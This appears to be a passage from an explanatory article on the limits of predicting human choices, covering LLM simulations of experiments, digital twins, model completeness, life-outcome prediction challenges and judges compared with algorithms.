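In the simulations, models did worse when the effect depended on more steps, such as other players' responses or several rounds of interaction. The average simulation score across models was 0.53 for experiments on markets and reputation but 0.01 for those on networks and communication. The models' stated predictions for the network and communication experiments scored 0.60.

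Zheng and colleagues also gave GLM-5.3 background on the experiment, material from classic studies, and the model's own prediction of the result, but none of these made a significant difference. Rewording the instruction that assigned the model its role had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 0.220 to 0.593 across paraphrases. So Kong and colleagues' success with extra context may depend on the experiment and on exactly how the researcher describes it.

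The gap between how well models state effects and how well they produce them in simulations is probably somewhat smaller than the scores suggest. Models may remember the results of classic studies, which helps them state a direction. The simulations also counted almost any difference as an effect, so chance could decide the direction when an effect was weak. And if some of the classic findings are wrong, even a repeat of the studies with real people would score below 1. But Vivalt's results can't easily be explained by memory, and they also favour asking directly. A forecaster who needs only the average effect should probably ask the model for it instead of simulating a group of people.

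### Simulating a particular person

Digital twins might do better than a generic crowd, because each twin has facts about a real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how much those facts help by building twins of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared each person's answers with their twin's.

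The table shows accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 – 1/6, or 0.83. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
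|---|---|---|
| All of their earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of answers about a person improved accuracy by only 1.4 points over giving it no information about the person, and the improvement over demographic facts alone could be due to chance. The correlation improved more but was still low at 0.197, which means the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people.

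The two measures can disagree because twins can rank people correctly while getting their answers wrong. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4. Given only demographic facts, both of their twins might answer 3. Given all the facts, the twins might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is off by 1 in both cases, but only the second pair correctly shows which person feels less in control.

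The twins' answers also varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers the model gave without any information about the person than to the person's own. Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, among others, but the best correlation was 0.232, from a setting of GPT-4.1.

Giving the twins more facts about each person didn't make them respond to the choice set as people do. The facts included the person's answers in 16 earlier experiments on biases, but the twins showed neither the attraction effect nor the compromise effect. In another study, people showed the default effect, which is the tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed it strongly in a well-known version of the experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had learned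 the published result from their training text. A test that used only famous experiments would therefore overstate how closely the twins match people.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern with other models. They tested for 16 effects that people in the same dataset had shown. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, but the other five models reproduced only five to seven each. When people estimate the number of African countries, mentioning a high or low number first tends to pull their estimates towards it. Three of the models nearly always gave the correct answer, 54, whatever number came first. In a question about a risky vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but for most models, fewer than 10% of the twins did.

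Zhang and Ma also tested whether twins respond to the period they are set in. They used surveys that followed people through the Covid-19 pandemic, and added the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events to the prompt. When asked, the models usually recognised the dates and events. But DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whichever of these the prompt included.

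## How much of the remaining error is context, and how much is chance?

A model may mispredict someone's choice because the record lacks the context that explains it, or because the person is inconsistent. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally may take tea one day and coffee the next for no reason that anybody could have recorded. If most of the remaining error comes from inconsistency, collecting more context will do little to reduce it.

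A single dataset usually can't show how much of the remaining error comes from context and how much from chance. Suppose a canteen's undated sales records show that 70% of customers take tea and the rest take coffee. Each customer might choose at random, with a 70% chance of tea. Or 70% of customers might always take tea and the rest always take coffee. Or everyone might take tea on cool days, which make up 70% of the year, and coffee on warm ones. The records would look the same in all three cases, however many there were.

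A researcher can learn more by having the same people choose twice. If each choice is random, with a 70% chance of one option and a 30% chance of the other, a person's two choices will match 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

| What determines the drink | Same choice twice in one day | Same choice on two random days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 58% | 58% |
| Lasting tastes | 100% | 100% |
| The weather | 100% | 58% |

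If people answer differently when they repeat a choice on another day, researchers can't tell whether the difference is due to chance or a change in the weather. Repeating the choice on the same day avoids this problem, but people may remember their first answer and stick to it, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

The researcher could also add the weather to the records. In another canteen, half the days are cool, and customers take tea 90% of the time on cool days and 50% on warm ones. A forecaster who always predicts a 70% chance of tea has an average squared error of 0.21, and one who uses the weather to predict has an error of 0.17. The weather therefore explains about a fifth of the error, and the rest could be due to chance or some other context.

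Weather might also coincide with something else that affects tea sales, such as exam season. If the canteen turned up its heating on randomly chosen days, exams would be an unlikely explanation for any difference in sales. Experiments like this can show that a particular context matters, but they can't show that the remaining error is chance, because there may be a variable that nobody thought to record or change. The noise that Thomas and colleagues found in online gambles may not all be chance either, since people who seem to guess may be reacting to a distraction at home.

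### How good could a model be?

Anderson and Bjarnadottir (2024), in *As good as it gets?*, give the example of two students with the same race, gender, degree subject, grades and test score. A model given only these facts must predict the same salary for both. If one later earns $90,000 and the other $50,000, any prediction between the two is off by $20,000 on average. No model can do better without another fact about the students.

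The lowest achievable error is the error that even a perfect model would make with the recorded information. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, use it to define how complete a model is:

completeness = (naive error – model error) / (naive error – lowest achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a simple rule, such as guessing. A model that does no better than the rule scores 0%, and one that predicts everything predictable scores 100%.

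*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, applies this to 179 students in Zurich who put a cash value on each of 50 lotteries. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers predicted each answer from the average of other answers to the same lottery. A formula that uses only the prizes and probabilities can hardly beat this average, because it must also give everyone the same prediction for a given lottery.

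| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The lottery's average payoff (naive) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility, an older economic theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer to each lottery | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory, the calculation is (103.81 – 67.38) / (103.81 – 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23, or 95%. The theory leaves almost two thirds of the naive error, but a better formula with the same inputs could remove very little of what remains.

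More information could remove some of the remaining error. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, then predicted new participants' answers to the other 45. The lowest achievable error fell to 55.45. Prospect theory, fitted separately to each group, had an error of 57.14, which is lower than any model could achieve without the groups. The comparison is rough because the test used fewer people and lotteries. It still suggests that part of the apparent chance came from lasting differences between people, and that recording relevant context would reduce the lowest achievable error in the same way.

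Completeness also depends on which problems researchers choose. Fudenberg and colleagues used games with three actions per player to test a theory in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Across 359 games, the theory mispredicted 49% of choices. Guessing mispredicted 67%, and the lowest achievable error was 41%, so the theory was 68% complete. In games where one action was much better than the others against an opponent choosing at random, the theory mispredicted 28% of choices and the lowest achievable error was 27%, so it was 97% complete.

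In another task, people made up sequences of eight coin flips that were supposed to look random, and the models predicted the last flip from the first seven. Always predicting a 50% chance of heads gives a squared error of 0.25, and the lowest achievable error was 0.244, so even a perfect theory would have removed only 2% of the error. The better of the two theories tested achieved 14% of that reduction. Chance seems to account for most of the error here, as we would expect when people are trying to be unpredictable.

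*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, reports that several papers have found economic models nearly complete, meaning that the models predict almost as well as possible from the variables in the papers' data. For those problems, researchers would probably gain more by recording new information than by looking for a better formula.

### How consistent are people with themselves?

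In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games, then repeated both two weeks later. The researchers made a digital twin of each participant by giving a language model the interview transcript.

On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, people repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The model matched their first answers 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. Park and colleagues divide the model's figure by the people's:

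normalised accuracy = 68.85% / 81.25% = 0.85

The 85% figure means the model matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own, not that it got 85% of the answers right.

A perfect model could have a normalised accuracy above 1. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of saying yes each time they are asked a question. Their two answers match 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90 / 0.82, or 1.10. The model beats the retest because chance affects both of the person's answers but needn't affect the prediction. Existing models therefore have more room to improve than the gap between 0.85 and 1.

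Some of the changed answers were not due to chance. The news, a person's mood or their circumstances can change in two weeks, so a retest counts some effects of context as inconsistency, as it did with the weather in the canteen.

A later version of the study used Claude Opus 5.5 and also gave it people's answers to other survey questions. The model matched people's answers 73% of the time, compared with 80% for people matching their own answers.

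The economic games were harder to predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average. The interview-based simulations in the later version were off by 0.28, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. Random choices would have been off by 0.39. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

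### Predicting lives

People's choices in a game depend on what happens within a few minutes, but over several years much more can happen that nobody records. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how American families were doing when a child was 15. The teams had up to 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and the actual results for half of the families. The six outcomes included the child's grades, eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. Each outcome depends on many people's choices rather than a single one.

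The organisers scored predictions with

R² = 1 – (squared error of the prediction / squared error of predicting the average)

so a perfect prediction scores 1. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. According to Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, the best score for grades was 0.19, which means the typical error was only 10% smaller than if the team had predicted average grades for every child. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

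The teams used many methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best ones were to the truth, and they tended to fail on the same families, so the choice of method doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The choice of outcomes doesn't seem to have been the main problem either. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, the complicated models usually did little better than a simple procedure.

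To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide squared error into two parts:

squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among families whose records are identical. Learning error is how far the model's prediction is from the average outcome for those families. Data on more families reduce only the learning error. More variables can reduce the irreducible error, but they make learning harder. A model with an effect for each of 1,000 variables and each pair of them has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the Challenge had only 2,121 families to train on.

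The interviews revealed real cases like Meehl's broken leg. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.06 out of 4 for a girl called Bella, but she got 1.50. Her father had died after the last survey used for the predictions, and her mother had become depressed. A boy called Charles got 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15 in a term when he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then banned him from working there, and his grades recovered. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because a neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when her mother was involved in illegal activities.

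But Lundberg and colleagues didn't find a short list of missing variables that would have greatly improved the predictions. Each family had its own hidden context, so a survey designer would have had to ask about neighbours, basements and much else that didn't matter to most families.

### Estimating how much is chance

Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of chance separately, because they know where it comes from. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. The best model that used survey data identified 66% of the people who had a child, and was right about 91% of the people it predicted would have one. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures and is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.76.

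Sivak and colleagues then simulated a population in which only age, relationship status, intentions and chance determined who had a child. Chance affected how long it took to conceive, whether a pregnancy led to a birth, and whether contraception failed. The best possible model of this population scored between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. As a rough estimate, these kinds of chance explain between a quarter and just over half of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score. The rest could come from missing information, imperfect models or other kinds of chance.

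Training the survey model on more than about 1,000 people helped little, but asking people about their intentions to have children helped a lot. A model that used only those stated intentions scored 0.64, compared with 0.25 for one that used age, education and other basic facts. Government registers don't record intentions, and the best register model predicted less accurately than the survey model on the same people, even though it had learned from 4 million people.

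### When extra information makes predictions worse

People often know something that a model doesn't, but they may misinterpret it. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial can see how the defendant behaves in court, as well as the case file. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions and found that it can outperform the judges. They conclude that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were a useful signal.

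A model that imitates a judge can make better decisions than the judge, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 defendants have light criminal records and would miss their court date 10% of the time if released. Another 100 have heavy records and would miss it 40% of the time. The judge releases 80 of the first group and 40 of the second, relying partly on impressions formed in court. The model learns that the judge is more likely to release people with light records. If it also releases 120 people, starting with those it predicts the judge is most likely to release, it releases all 100 people with light records and 20 with heavy ones.

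| Who decides | Light records released | Heavy records released | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, if the impressions are noise | 80 | 40 | 8 + 16 = 24 |
| Model of the judge | 100 | 20 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| Judge, if the impressions are insight | 80 | 40 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

The last row assumes that the judge's impressions pick out people who would miss court only 5% of the time in the first group and 10% in the second. The judge would then easily beat the model. The real judges did worse than a model of themselves, which suggests that their extra information did more harm than good on average. The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the defendants who stayed in jail would have done if released, and judges may care about more than the outcome researchers measure.

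Whatever swayed the judges is still context for someone predicting their decisions. If a defendant's manner affects whether the judge grants release, the forecaster needs to know about it, even if it doesn't help predict whether the defendant will come back to court.

Unlike a courtroom impression, the death of Bella's father is something most people would expect to hurt a child's schoolwork. But Lundberg and colleagues heard about it after her grades had fallen, and they chose to interview many children whose grades the best model had predicted badly. The interviewer asking the questions didn't know the grades, but the families did, and people can usually find a reason for a bad year. To know how far to lower a forecast when a parent dies, a modeller would need the grades of all the children who lost a parent, including those who kept doing well.
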